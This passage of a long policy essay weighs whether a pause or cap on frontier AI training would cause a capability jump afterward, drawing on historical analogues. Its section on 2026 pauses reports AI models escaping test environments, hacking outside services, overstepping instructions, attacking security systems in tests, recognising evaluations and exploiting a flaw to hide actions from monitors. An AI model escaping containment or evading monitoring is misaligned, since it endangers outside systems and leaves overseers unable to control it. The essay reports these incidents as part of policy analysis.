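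The results also depend on the trend before the pause, because a stock of chips matters less when algorithms improve faster. If algorithms had been improving tenfold a year before the pause, as Ho guesses, 125x would represent only 1.2 years of progress.

### Gains that appear only at scale

The example assumed without explanation that a cap would slow algorithmic progress by more than half. The amount of unused capability that builds up depends heavily on why progress slows.

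In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated where the historical gains came from. The threefold rate implies that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team trained small models with particular improvements removed and measured how much more computation the models needed to reach the same performance. Together, all the improvements they tested reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. Including published estimates for other improvements still left the total below a factor of 100.

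They then trained models of several sizes. The transformer, the design introduced in 2017 that most language models use, increased its advantage over an older design, the LSTM, as models improved, from about 8 times as efficient at one level of performance to 29 times at a more demanding one. If that trend is extended to the scale of a typical notable model of 2023, the switch to transformers would account for an efficiency gain of about 350-fold. A better rule for dividing computation between model size and training data contributed a further 3.7-fold, and this advantage also grew on larger runs. Measured in logarithms, these two changes made up 88% of the improvement the team could explain.

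If this is right, much of the apparent progress from new methods came from using a few old methods on ever larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power, including legal ones, may slow algorithmic progress substantially. Such a slowdown would make a cap more effective while it lasts but the jump in capability afterwards bigger.

In the example, algorithmic progress slows from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, losing a factor of two each year. If that factor had come from larger runs, developers who get 125 times the computing power also recover three years of it, or 8x. Together these make 1,000x, the whole gap, so α is 1. If algorithmic progress slowed because researchers had fewer ideas, developers recover only the 125x, and α stays at 0.7.

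Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case, in which capability *C* depends on algorithms *A* and training computation *T* like this:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Once algorithms are ahead of computation, better algorithms add no capability until computation catches up. If *A* and *T* are equal when the pause starts, all new methods build up unused under a cap, just as they do under a ban, and the example's jump under a cap rises from 125x to about 420x. The formula is meant as an illustration, not as a description of real models.

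There are good reasons to doubt that dependence on scale is this strong. Ho and colleagues had judged that better methods had a negligible effect on how fast performance improves with scale. Their data came from models that differed in many ways at once, so a controlled experiment should detect such an effect better. But the transformers in Gundlach's experiments had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the team had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude of computation. Ho also points out in his essay that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation. He thinks better data explains this more easily than dependence on scale does. Companies now filter their training text heavily, add text written by other models, and pay for custom practice problems. They could do most of that under a cap.

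The evidence supports some dependence on scale, but not enough to estimate how much. It still suggests that α = 0.7 is a low estimate if chip production continues at the old rate during the cap.

### Whether scarcity makes researchers more efficient

Some people expect a legal cap on computing power to speed up algorithmic progress. As long as developers can get much more computing power every year, they look for methods that make good use of it. Under a cap, they can compete only by doing more with a fixed amount. They might then find efficient methods that nobody had looked for, and if those methods also worked on large runs, the cap would end with more unused capability than anyone had planned for.

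Cunningham and colleagues take this possibility seriously. Today's methods may favour large runs because developers have been making their runs larger and so had no reason to look for alternatives. Academic researchers, who have less computing power, already do some work on getting more from small runs.

Companies already want efficiency, because a method that halves the cost of training lets them train a better model with the same chips. That is a reason to doubt that large savings lie undiscovered for lack of interest. The best answer to this objection is that researchers' time is limited too, so a company may reasonably prefer a dozen small improvements that will probably work to one radical idea that probably won't, until a cap makes the small ones inadequate.

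Nobody has observed a leading AI company working under a cap on computation, so the evidence is indirect. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 improvements used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and for each one added up the computation behind the experiments in the paper that introduced it. The experiments in the transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 operations, on a machine with eight chips. A quarter of the improvements needed almost no computation, often because they only made the same mathematics run faster. Researchers limited to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, or to the computation that trained the 2019 model GPT-2, could have made about half of the 36.

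Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His totals leave out failed experiments and many of the later checks on larger models, so the research used more computation than they show. But researchers could have been more careful with computation if they had had less of it. For experiments that need significant computation, the amount required is rising about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, a typical one will need about 10^24 operations by 2028.

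Even so, a cap of 10^26 operations on each training run would be a hundred times higher than that. Barnett studied much tighter limits, on all the computation available to a researcher. A cap that binds only the largest runs would leave plenty of computation for experiments, and would free the chips that developers had intended for bigger models. If algorithmic progress did slow under such a cap, the cause would more likely be the loss of scale than a lack of computation for experiments, and the loss of scale reverses when the cap ends.

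Scale also affects which discoveries researchers can recognise. A method that looks mediocre in a small experiment might be excellent in a large one. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good on small runs and fail on large ones. Developers leaving a cap would have methods that nobody had tried at full size, and some would work less well than they had hoped.

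In the worked example, redirecting research towards efficiency would mostly shorten the delay, without making the jump larger. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year under the cap, the capped world would gain 27x, the gap would be 125x, and the extra chips could close all of it. The jump would still be 125x, but the pause would produce no lasting delay. If scarcity pushed progress up to fourfold a year, developers would end up about four months ahead of where they would have been without a pause. This worst case for a cap requires researchers to discover more after losing access to larger runs than they did before.

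### When AI systems do the research

Better models help researchers find better methods, which lead to better models. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for this loop to accelerate progress without any growth in chips or human staff, each extra point on the capability index described above would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive over a period in which models gained 16 points, which works out to roughly 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. They conclude that progress isn't currently accelerating by itself, but the loop is getting stronger.

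Under a cap, better methods still produce better models, which can then help find further improvements. A training ban breaks this loop because the models stop improving. Developers could still run more copies of their existing models, but this may not help much. When METR had AI agents look for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, they found the easy improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars, much earlier than it does for human researchers. A company with ten times the chips and the same model might therefore make far less than ten times the progress. This supports assuming slow algorithmic progress under a ban, but less so under a cap.

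Other signs suggest that AI already does more of the work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, added code representing a very large amount of effort on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year earlier. Outsiders can check very little of what happens inside the companies. When METR assessed research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to Globaia.

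The loop matters most when the pause ends, because the first large models trained afterward would immediately start helping to design the next ones. If their contribution per point has risen above 15% by then, progress could keep accelerating after developers have used up the stored chips and methods, and α would understate the progress that followed the pause.

### Improvements that need no larger training run

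A cap on pre-training leaves much of AI development unrestricted. Developers can still improve a pre-trained model with feedback and practice problems, a stage called post-training. They can also give it more computation for each answer, so that it works through a problem at length, or connect it to software for running programs, searching for information and checking its results.

These improvements can be large. Ho's essay cites estimates that single advances in post-training have been equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in training computation. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved on science and mathematics tests about as much as they would have with ten times the computation, though they cost much more to run. Checking answers with a program also helps. If a model solves a problem half the time and the program can recognise a correct answer,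 two independent attempts raise the success rate to 75%.

If a cap covers only pre-training, companies can use their spare chips for ever longer post-training on problems with checkable answers. A cap on all the computation that goes into a model prevents this. Neither a cap nor a ban on training stops people from writing better software around a finished model, and inspectors could not easily find the few hundred lines of code involved.

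People use these improvements immediately, so they reduce the delay and add little to the stock of unused capability. A three-year pause that appears to have stopped progress may have allowed a good deal of it, especially in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the results. The gains might shrink with time, because the easiest come first and there is a limit to how much better tools can improve what a fixed model does.

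The restart could also feel abrupt. People normally take months to find out what a new model can do and to build suitable software for it. After a long pause, the software would already exist, and a much stronger model could replace the old one inside it in days.

### Why stored compute takes time to use

None of the multiples in the table describes the first week, because the chips would be spread over many data centres and most would be busy serving customers. Moving them to training would reduce a company's income, and the company could not always put them in one place. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts updates from Epoch AI, includes a forecast that no data centre will have much more capacity than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Companies can train one model across several sites, but that is harder to do well.

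A larger run needs more data too. Most developers increase a model's size and its training data in equal proportion, so with 125 times the computation, they would want a model about 11 times larger and about 11 times as much data. They could have existing models write some of the data during the pause, but they would still need experiments to find out whether it helped. The settings that work on one run also often have to change on the next.

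Careful developers would increase the size of their training runs in steps, such as three fivefold increases to reach 125x. If each step took four months to prepare, train and test, they would use up the stored computing power in a year. They would also make an ordinary year's progress that year, so they would cover 2.8 years of the old trend in one. A developer that feared its rivals could try the whole 125x increase at once, but it would then be training a model far larger than any it had experience with.

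## What happened after earlier pauses

The estimates that a three-year pause would lead to a jump worth between 0.8 and 2.2 years of progress depend on growth rates that a pause might change. Another way to judge the danger is to look at technologies that stopped and started again, as Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts did in the 2023 survey that Elmore cited.

### Heninger's survey

Heninger imagined a five-year worldwide ban on AI progress, and reasoned that if AI would quickly return to its old trend afterwards, other technologies should sometimes have done something similar. Many of them depend on one crucial input, such as engines for vehicles or steel for large structures. He defined his terms loosely to include as many cases as possible. Progress could mean lower costs, higher production or a new record, and the input could be as broad as a country's industrial capacity.

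He searched two collections, which together gave him several hundred graphs. The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's average cost and the quantity produced over time. AI Impacts' own investigation of discontinuous progress has 21 case studies, mostly of record performances. He looked for graphs with a clear upward trend, then a flat stretch, then a steep climb back to the trend, and investigated the causes of each one he found. He counted a case only if something outside the technology, such as a law or a war, had caused the flat stretch and better inputs had caused the climb. He also tried to think of technologies that a government had banned and later fully allowed again.

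He found no case that matched what people fear for AI. Many of the graphs had no clear trend, and many showed a pause followed by growth at the old rate or slower. Sudden jumps were rare and followed accelerating growth more often than they followed a pause.

The nearest match was the land speed record. In 1939 John Cobb drove at 370 miles an hour. Factories then switched to more urgent work during the Second World War, and apart from Cobb's record of 394 in 1947, nobody made much progress until a jet car first broke the record in 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft in the meantime, but private buyers could not easily get one until after the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. By the end of 1965 the record was 601 miles an hour, and then it stalled again.

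The record was 134 miles an hour in 1922 and rose by about 14 a year until the war. At that rate it would have reached about 730 in 1965. The jet cars made up 207 of the 337 miles an hour between Cobb's last record and that projection, so the recovered share, α, was roughly 0.6. This estimate changes a lot with the starting year, and cars with piston engines might never have kept up the pre-war pace.

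The land speed record is also an imperfect example of a pause imposed from outside, because car builders were free to try for a new record during the 18 years after the war ended in 1945. Heninger notes that record cars cost at most tens of millions of dollars and had no strategic importance. If land speed had mattered more, somebody might have fitted a jet engine much earlier, and the record would have risen more smoothly. Record cars were also such a tiny part of the jet engine market that engine makers lost nothing when the sport stopped, whereas chip makers would lose some of their best customers under a ban on AI training.

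The graph for optical cables looks most like an overhang. Their performance, measured as data rate multiplied by distance, rose, flattened, and then jumped back to the old trend. The slowdown came from a technical difficulty rather than an imposed pause. Engineers improved the cables in generations, and most new generations needed one important change, but the fourth needed three that had to work together, so it arrived late and brought a bigger gain. Progress in particle accelerators similarly slowed when physicists ran out of improvements to one design, and sped up again after they invented another.

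Heninger excludes both because the delay came from the technology itself. One commenter on his post argued that growth after an obstacle disappears shouldn't depend on whether the obstacle was a law. The commenter is partly right, because two finished improvements that are useless without a third are stored capability, much like a training method that developers have worked out but are not allowed to use. However, engineers kept working on cables throughout the slow years, whereas a ban on AI training would send many researchers to other jobs.

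Heninger also considered alcohol, which the United States banned from 1920 to 1933. Industrial methods improved in those years and other countries went on brewing, so American producers might have returned with much lower costs. He couldn't find comparable cost data from before and after Prohibition. Americans drank less after it than before, but this is very weak evidence against a sudden fall in price, because Prohibition ended during the Great Depression, when people had less money for drink.

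### Why he thinks overhang is rare

Heninger gives three explanations, which he calls speculative. First, governments seldom lift a ban completely. Second, a ban dispels the excitement that new technologies depend on, since many of them lose money and need investors who believe in their future. Investors may come back quickly once the ban ends, but students will have chosen other subjects and experienced staff will have changed careers. Third, demand for the input falls, as Elmore argued it would for chips.

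The argument about excitement is weaker than it was in 2023, because AI companies now have large revenues that a ban on training would not take away.

Heninger uses nuclear power to show that people don't expect overhang outside AI. In the 1960s, American reactors were quickly getting cheaper to build, until stricter safety regulation reversed the trend. People who want looser rules hope to cut costs tenfold, to their 1960s level. If they believed in full catch-up after a pause, they would extend the old trend to the present and expect reactors to cost about a millionth as much. He concedes that the trend would probably have ended long ago anyway.

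A commenter replied that materials alone set a minimum price, and that nuclear power does have a kind of overhang because hardly anyone has built the last several generations of better reactor designs. The industry has lost the workers and factories it would need to build them, so after deregulation it would grow slowly at first and faster once it had rebuilt. This seems more accurate than predicting either full catch-up or none. It also suggests that how AI development restarts after a pause depends on whether its workforce stays together, which it probably would under a compute cap but might not under a long ban on research.

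### How much the survey can show

Nearly all of the several hundred graphs in Heninger's survey are irrelevant to overhang. A technology provides evidence about overhang only if something outside it stopped its progress, its main input kept improving, and the restriction then ended. Of the cases Heninger describes, only land speed and alcohol come close to meeting these conditions. The land speed record made a partial jump, and nobody has the cost data for alcohol. The survey therefore provides good evidence that pauses of this kind are rare, but very little evidence about what follows them. Heninger concludes that overhang is plausible and would be bad, but that AI progress would more likely resume at its old rate or a slower one. The survey doesn't rule that out, but his three explanations support it better than the graphs do.

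Another objection is that computing power limits AI much more directly than engines limited cars. A car builder who wants to use a jet engine has to redesign nearly everything else, while an AI developer with ten times as many chips can use much the same training method on a larger scale and expect a better model. A commenter on Heninger's post argued that deep learning, the family of methods behind current AI, has also had overhangs, because new hardware repeatedly let researchers beat the best existing results just by trying methods that the old hardware could not run.

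In the best-known example, from 2012, researchers in Toronto trained an image-recognition network on two graphics cards made for video games. Its error rate in the field's main contest was 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Gamers had paid for years of progress in those chips, but hardly anyone in image recognition had been using them. No law had held the researchers back, so Heninger would not count the case, but it shows that AI can advance abruptly when researchers start using hardware that another market has already paid for. A ban on training that left current models on sale would create similar conditions, since the models' users would pay for the chips.

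### Battleships and aircraft carriers

Another commenter asked Heninger about the naval treaties between the world wars, which he had not examined. In 1922, five naval powers agreed in Washington to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to limit the size of later ones. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936. By the commenter's count, shipyards then built only ten new battleships but 141 aircraft carriers. The treaties had held back battleships while designers kept improving the planes that made carriers useful.

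Heninger looked up the total tonnage of many countries' navies from 1865 to 2011. The figures seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps for Italy, but not for the other great powers. A writer on naval history then convinced him not to trust the figures. They combined warships with support vessels and active ships with reserve ships, gave the wrong year for the retirement of the last battleship, and in places seemed to be off by a factor of ten. Heninger concluded that no data for the period were accurate even to within a factor of two. He also thought that a navy's size mostly reflects how threatened a country feels and how much it spends.

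The commenter tried again without the tonnage data. Counting each small escort carrier as 0.3 of a full-sized one, he calculated that the American carrier force had grown about eightfold by 1945, and he said Japan's admirals had not planned for anything like it. Someone else replied that the United States was at war with Japan and would have built many ships with or without the treaties. The main problem with this case is that the restart happened during a rearmament race and then a world war, so nobody can separate the effect of stored-up designs from that of enormous spending.

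The treaties are more useful as an example of how countries behave under a cap. The Americans got more performance out of each permitted ton, Britain used a loophole, Italy lied about the weight of its ships, and Japan withdrew. A compute cap would encourage countries to behave similarly, including by shifting effort to whatever it didn't cover. If rivals abandoned the cap because they feared one another, they would spend heavily afterwards, and α could rise well above what had built up during the pause.

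### The nuclear test moratorium

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. They had no treaty obliging them to stop. The Soviet Union started again on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. The usual counts of their tests are:

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
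| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 |

The surge in nuclear testing after the moratorium looks much more like an overhang than anything in Heninger's survey. The Soviet Union carried out 59 tests in four months, including the largest explosion anyone has ever set off, and in 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union together tested far more than in any earlier year. Their weapons laboratories had stayed open during the moratorium, so they had new designs ready to test.

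Whether the two countries caught up depends on the baseline year. From 1959 to 1962 they averaged 61 tests a year, more than the 48 in 1957 but about half the 111 in 1958. The 1958 total was high partly because both countries rushed to finish tests before the moratorium began. AI developers who expected a cap would have the same reason to start their largest training runs early. If they did, some of the progress "lost" during the pause would have happened just before it.

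The United States kept building bombs during the moratorium on nuclear tests. Its stockpile grew from about 7,300 warheads in 1958 to about 22,000 in 1961, mostly from designs that already worked. Similarly, an AI company could run far more copies of its existing models during a ban on training. The Soviet Union was also better prepared to resume testing because it chose the date. The United States did not begin a new series of atmospheric tests until April 1962.

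The case resembles AI in its rivalry and secrecy, and in having laboratories that kept working through the pause. But the number of tests in the surge measures how busy the laboratories were, and a hundred tests don't necessarily make weapons much more powerful. AI models also now help to design their successors, which bombs did not do.

In August 1963, less than two years after the moratorium collapsed, the same three countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad, remained legal, and the United States carried out dozens a year. The Cuban missile crisis and alarm about fallout from the 1961–62 tests helped bring the treaty about, so it can't be credited entirely to the moratorium. Still, the moratorium's collapse didn't prevent a lasting limit, and the negotiators had already spent several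 years working on how to detect violations.

### The pause in gain-of-function research

In October 2014, after accidents in federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or help them spread between mammals. These experiments are a type of gain-of-function research. The pause affected about twenty projects, and officials soon let some of them continue.

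When the government lifted the pause in December 2017, nobody had found a way to make such experiments safe. Officials replaced the pause with a panel that reviewed work expected to create an especially dangerous virus before the government funded it. The panel had to consider whether the likely benefits justified the risk, whether a safer experiment would answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could do the work securely. By early 2019 it had approved two influenza projects. In May 2025 a presidential order again suspended funding for dangerous experiments of this kind.

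Some capability built up in those three years because reading and writing genetic material kept getting cheaper. But this produced no visible rush of experiments, because researchers needed permission for each project and the panel worked slowly. This supports Carlsmith's view that requiring approval for each step can prevent a sudden jump after a pause that solved nothing.

The comparison with AI is weak in other ways. The pause affected a few academic laboratories that depended on one government for money and had no investors to satisfy or products to sell. It covered only federally funded work, so scientists abroad or with private money could carry on. A government that reviewed frontier training runs one by one would face much richer applicants, who could argue that every month of delay helped China.

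### The AI pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI companies began to pause some of their own work. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI stopped and restarted work in stages. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon reopened a more restricted way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models it intended to release. Smaller training runs and safety evaluations then went ahead, while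 the largest planned run waited. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted that run on 28 August under new security requirements and kept some smaller experiments on hold.

OpenAI put up with "great cost and delays to frontier research" to do this, and some of the burden is permanent. The company now has automated systems watch its models as they train, which it estimates adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models being watched. The same chips therefore accomplish somewhat less than they did before the pause. If a longer pause ended with similar requirements, they would shrink the jump a little, but a 20% overhead would hardly matter to a developer whose usable computing power had grown 36-fold.

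When OpenAI tempted its models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, up from 59%. But OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running research projects, so a two-week pause can explain only a small part of it. Astra also often recognised that it was being tested, which makes the results less informative.

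About three weeks after the large run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. News reports at the time, including Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, linked the decision to agents that had overstepped their instructions on US government websites. The company said it expected to need more pauses as the technology developed.

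OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days. It had teams of agents attack its defences, and the agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company repaired the weaknesses the agents had used and resumed training on 1 October, with internet access blocked. It did not announce this until 23 October, three weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had separately found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the repairs.

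OpenAI's two pauses are a small example of stopping without a solution. After the July incident the company improved its security and resumed, and within weeks another model had got out. During the second pause, the company found holes it had missed during the first. The first pause didn't remove the danger that had prompted it, but that doesn't mean it failed, because nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without it.

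New models continued to appear in the autumn. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it did not reliably stay within its instructions, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google within ten days of one another. OpenAI's pause might not be apparent from release dates alone.

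### What pauses of a few weeks can show

The releases don't show whether pauses cause a jump in capabilities or whether developers quickly make up the time. If the world's AI computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, two weeks add only about 5%. That corresponds to about a third of a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, far too little to notice between one model and the next. OpenAI also kept doing other research during its pauses, and nobody outside the company knows when it would have released its models without them.

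Short pauses also cannot test Heninger's explanations. Chip makers had no reason to cut production when their customers would be buying again within a month, and researchers had no reason to look for other jobs. Investors were not put off either. Anthropic, which had paused some of its training environments over the summer, raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Chip makers, researchers and investors might have behaved very differently if a law had banned frontier training for three years.

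The pauses do show that a leading company can stop its most important training, continue safety work on its existing models, and restart in stages. They also show how hard it is for outsiders to tell what has stopped, which would matter a great deal under an agreement between rivals.

Anthropic's latest delay is longer and did not follow an accident. The company has postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety work has not progressed enough by then. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Anthropic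 will now wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.

This delay could provide slightly better evidence about catch-up. Other research can continue while pre-training waits, and METR found in November that AI assistance makes Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. The January run might therefore use better methods or more chips than the November run would have, or it might be the same run six weeks late because so many people had moved to safety work. Anthropic could show which happened by publishing its plans for both runs. That would be the first direct measurement of α at a leading AI company, though only for a six-week delay.

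## How the pause is lifted

Anthropic can end its six-week delay whenever it chooses, but a pause of several years that binds many companies or countries might end in a way nobody planned. How such a pause ends largely determines whether the capability built up during it does any harm.

In the earlier example, a three-year cap left developers with 125 times as much computing power for a single training run as before. If governments raise the cap slowly enough, progress continues at its old pace without a jump. The stored chips cause a jump only if the cap disappears quickly or somebody secretly trains on them while it is in force.

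### How pauses end

A law with a fixed end date gives developers the most time to prepare. They can order chips, generate training data and have a large run ready to begin on the first legal day. Investors know when new models could start earning money, so they have a reason to keep building data centres. Rivals know the date too, which makes it hard for any company to hold back. A fixed date therefore probably leads to a very fast restart unless other rules take over when the pause ends.

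AI Futures Project treats a ban on improving frontier models as a stopgap until governments have measures under which training can resume. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares several of these measures and gives figures for two. One would make a company use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. If the company had used half its computing power to build better models before the pause, this rule would shrink a 125-fold jump in computing power for that work to about 12-fold. The other would make companies do their AI research with models nine months behind their best, so the first models trained after the pause could not immediately help design the next ones.

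A change of government also gives some warning, but a party that campaigned against the pause is unlikely to want strict rules in its place. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran ended this way. *AI breakout time* takes the deal as a model for an AI pause because its limits kept Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, giving inspectors time to catch a violation. In May 2018 a new American president withdrew from the deal. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then exceeded them in stages. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, compared with the 20% it had reached before the deal.

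The essay argues that politics broke the deal and that the design was sound. That may be right, but an AI pause would face the same kind of politics. Iran also had a reason to go slowly, because it hoped to win back sanctions relief. A company whose government had just repealed a pause would have no such reason.

The fastest restart would probably follow a war or an international crisis. A government that feared losing could take over civilian chips, skip safety reviews and spend without expecting a profit, and its rivals might feel they had to follow within days. The government could also prepare in secret and choose when to restart, as the Soviet Union did with nuclear testing in 1961.

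*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses game theory to work out how long two rival countries would have reason to keep a pause. While both obey it, their chips keep accumulating, so a country that secretly resumed training would need less and less time to get ahead. The agreement holds only while the other country could still respond in time. In the model, halving the cost of monitoring makes cooperation last until about month 32, while doubling the cost rules it out from the start. The paper applies this test to Plan A, AI Futures Project's proposal for a five-year pause in which inspectors count chips and audit data centres. To last the full 60 months, Plan A would need better conditions than the halved monitoring cost alone provides in that example.

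Those figures depend on guesses about what each country would gain by cheating, which nobody can measure. But the basic mechanism requires only that chips keep accumulating. The longer a pause lasts, the greater the temptation to break it and the larger the jump that would follow.

Evasion leaves the pause officially in place, but an evader has to hide its chips, which limits how fast it can progress. William Fithian, a statistician who helped write the ten-year proposal, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. A secret project with a tenth of Astra's chips would need methods ten times as efficient to match Astra in the same time. Reaching that efficiency would take about two years if methods improved threefold a year, or about ten months if they improved 16-fold a year, MIRI's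 median for catching up with existing models. Both rates come from a world without a pause, in which researchers share many of their results.

An evader would therefore probably start slowly, but if other countries discovered the evasion and concluded that they had been fools to comply, they could defect openly. *The Closing Window* notes that inspectors could not verify that anyone had deleted a dangerous model once it existed, so governments could not get back to where they were just by restoring the pause. It also predicts that evasion will get easier, since smaller countries are rapidly acquiring chips and AI companies keep publishing ways to train one model across scattered sites.

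The slowest restart comes when developers have to produce safety evidence first. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper, proposes that a developer pause when testing finds dangerous capabilities in its model. Other developers would pause too, and they would resume only after meeting certain conditions. The weakest version relies on public pressure, and the strongest requires testing and pausing by law. In a delay-only pause, the evidence by definition falls short of a solution to alignment, but it might still justify one more step, followed by another review. The danger is that reviewers who have said no for three years will come under pressure to accept whatever evidence there is.

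Some people favor a company pausing alone, with a plan to resume if no others join. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a version in which the company stops frontier training, moves its staff to alignment and product work, and starts again if its example doesn't persuade others. It could restart quickly because it would keep its staff. However, it would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were about to follow, and Irving admits that companies don't tend to act on such evidence.

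In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of a deal is serious. If negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. American development would then go only as fast as China's progress required, whatever the state of safety research. AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that had stopped completely.

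*What happens after we stop AI* takes the opposite approach and deliberately postpones deciding how the pause should end. It compares stopping AI to turning off a stove burner and only then deciding whether to turn it on again. This could hold together a coalition of people who agree on stopping but may disagree about what role AI should have in society. But if the pause broke down early, there would be no agreed plan for what came next.

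### Whether governments fully lift temporary bans

Heninger doubts that a government would lift an AI ban all at once, because regulations are easier to pass than to repeal. The coalition that won the ban will probably still exist when the end date approaches, and it will only have to defend the status quo. The industry that opposes the ban will have less money and influence. Even when a government does reverse a ban, it usually keeps some of the restrictions.

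Heninger gives the example of recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to stop some of these experiments, because nobody knew whether the altered organisms could spread disease. The halt was voluntary and covered only the kinds of work that seemed most dangerous, though Heninger describes it as a ban on all such work. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the halt with guidelines. The guidelines ruled out a few experiments and set precautions for the rest according to their estimated danger. For riskier work, the scientists wanted researchers to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Governments later relaxed the rules as researchers gained experience, but they are still stricter than before 1974.

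Asilomar shows that a pause can end without full proof of safety and without a sudden jump. The scientists resumed their experiments once they had worked out how to carry on carefully. But the halt lasted only about seven months, most of the people it bound supported it, and the experiments turned out to be less dangerous than the scientists had feared. AI companies have far more money at stake, and their work may not turn out to be less dangerous than feared.

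Heninger expected a ban to drive investors away, and their reaction to talk of a pause in September 2026 gives that some support. On the first trading day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Nvidia's shares fell 3%, Intel's fell 6%, and those of SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, fell 11%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). An analyst told the newspaper that a pause would not slow the industry's growth much, since companies could keep selling access to current models. Ten weeks later, investors put $81 billion into Anthropic, but there had been no legal ban, so this is only weak evidence that they would return as quickly after one.

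Heninger thought skilled people would return more slowly than money after a pause. Losing them may matter less now that AI agents do much of the research. A company could store its agents' models during a ten-year ban and use them for research again the day the ban ended, even if half its engineers had taken other jobs.

In his essay for the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett divided past moratoria into those that governments or scientists quickly lifted and those that became indefinite. He put the moratorium on recombinant DNA and the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research in the first group. The second included the moratorium on human cloning and the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which he said later became law. He thought there was a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date.

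Barnett argued that a temporary pause could become indefinite without anyone voting for an indefinite ban. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent exit. An AI pause might also last longer than planned if companies had to prove that a new system was safe before they could resume, since nobody knows how to prove that an AI is not hiding its intentions. Barnett doubted that companies could meet such a standard within decades.

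His two groups overlap, because the same technology can go through several pauses and restarts. The nuclear powers broke the 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing before they signed a treaty, and the US government paused gain-of-function funding a second time in 2025.

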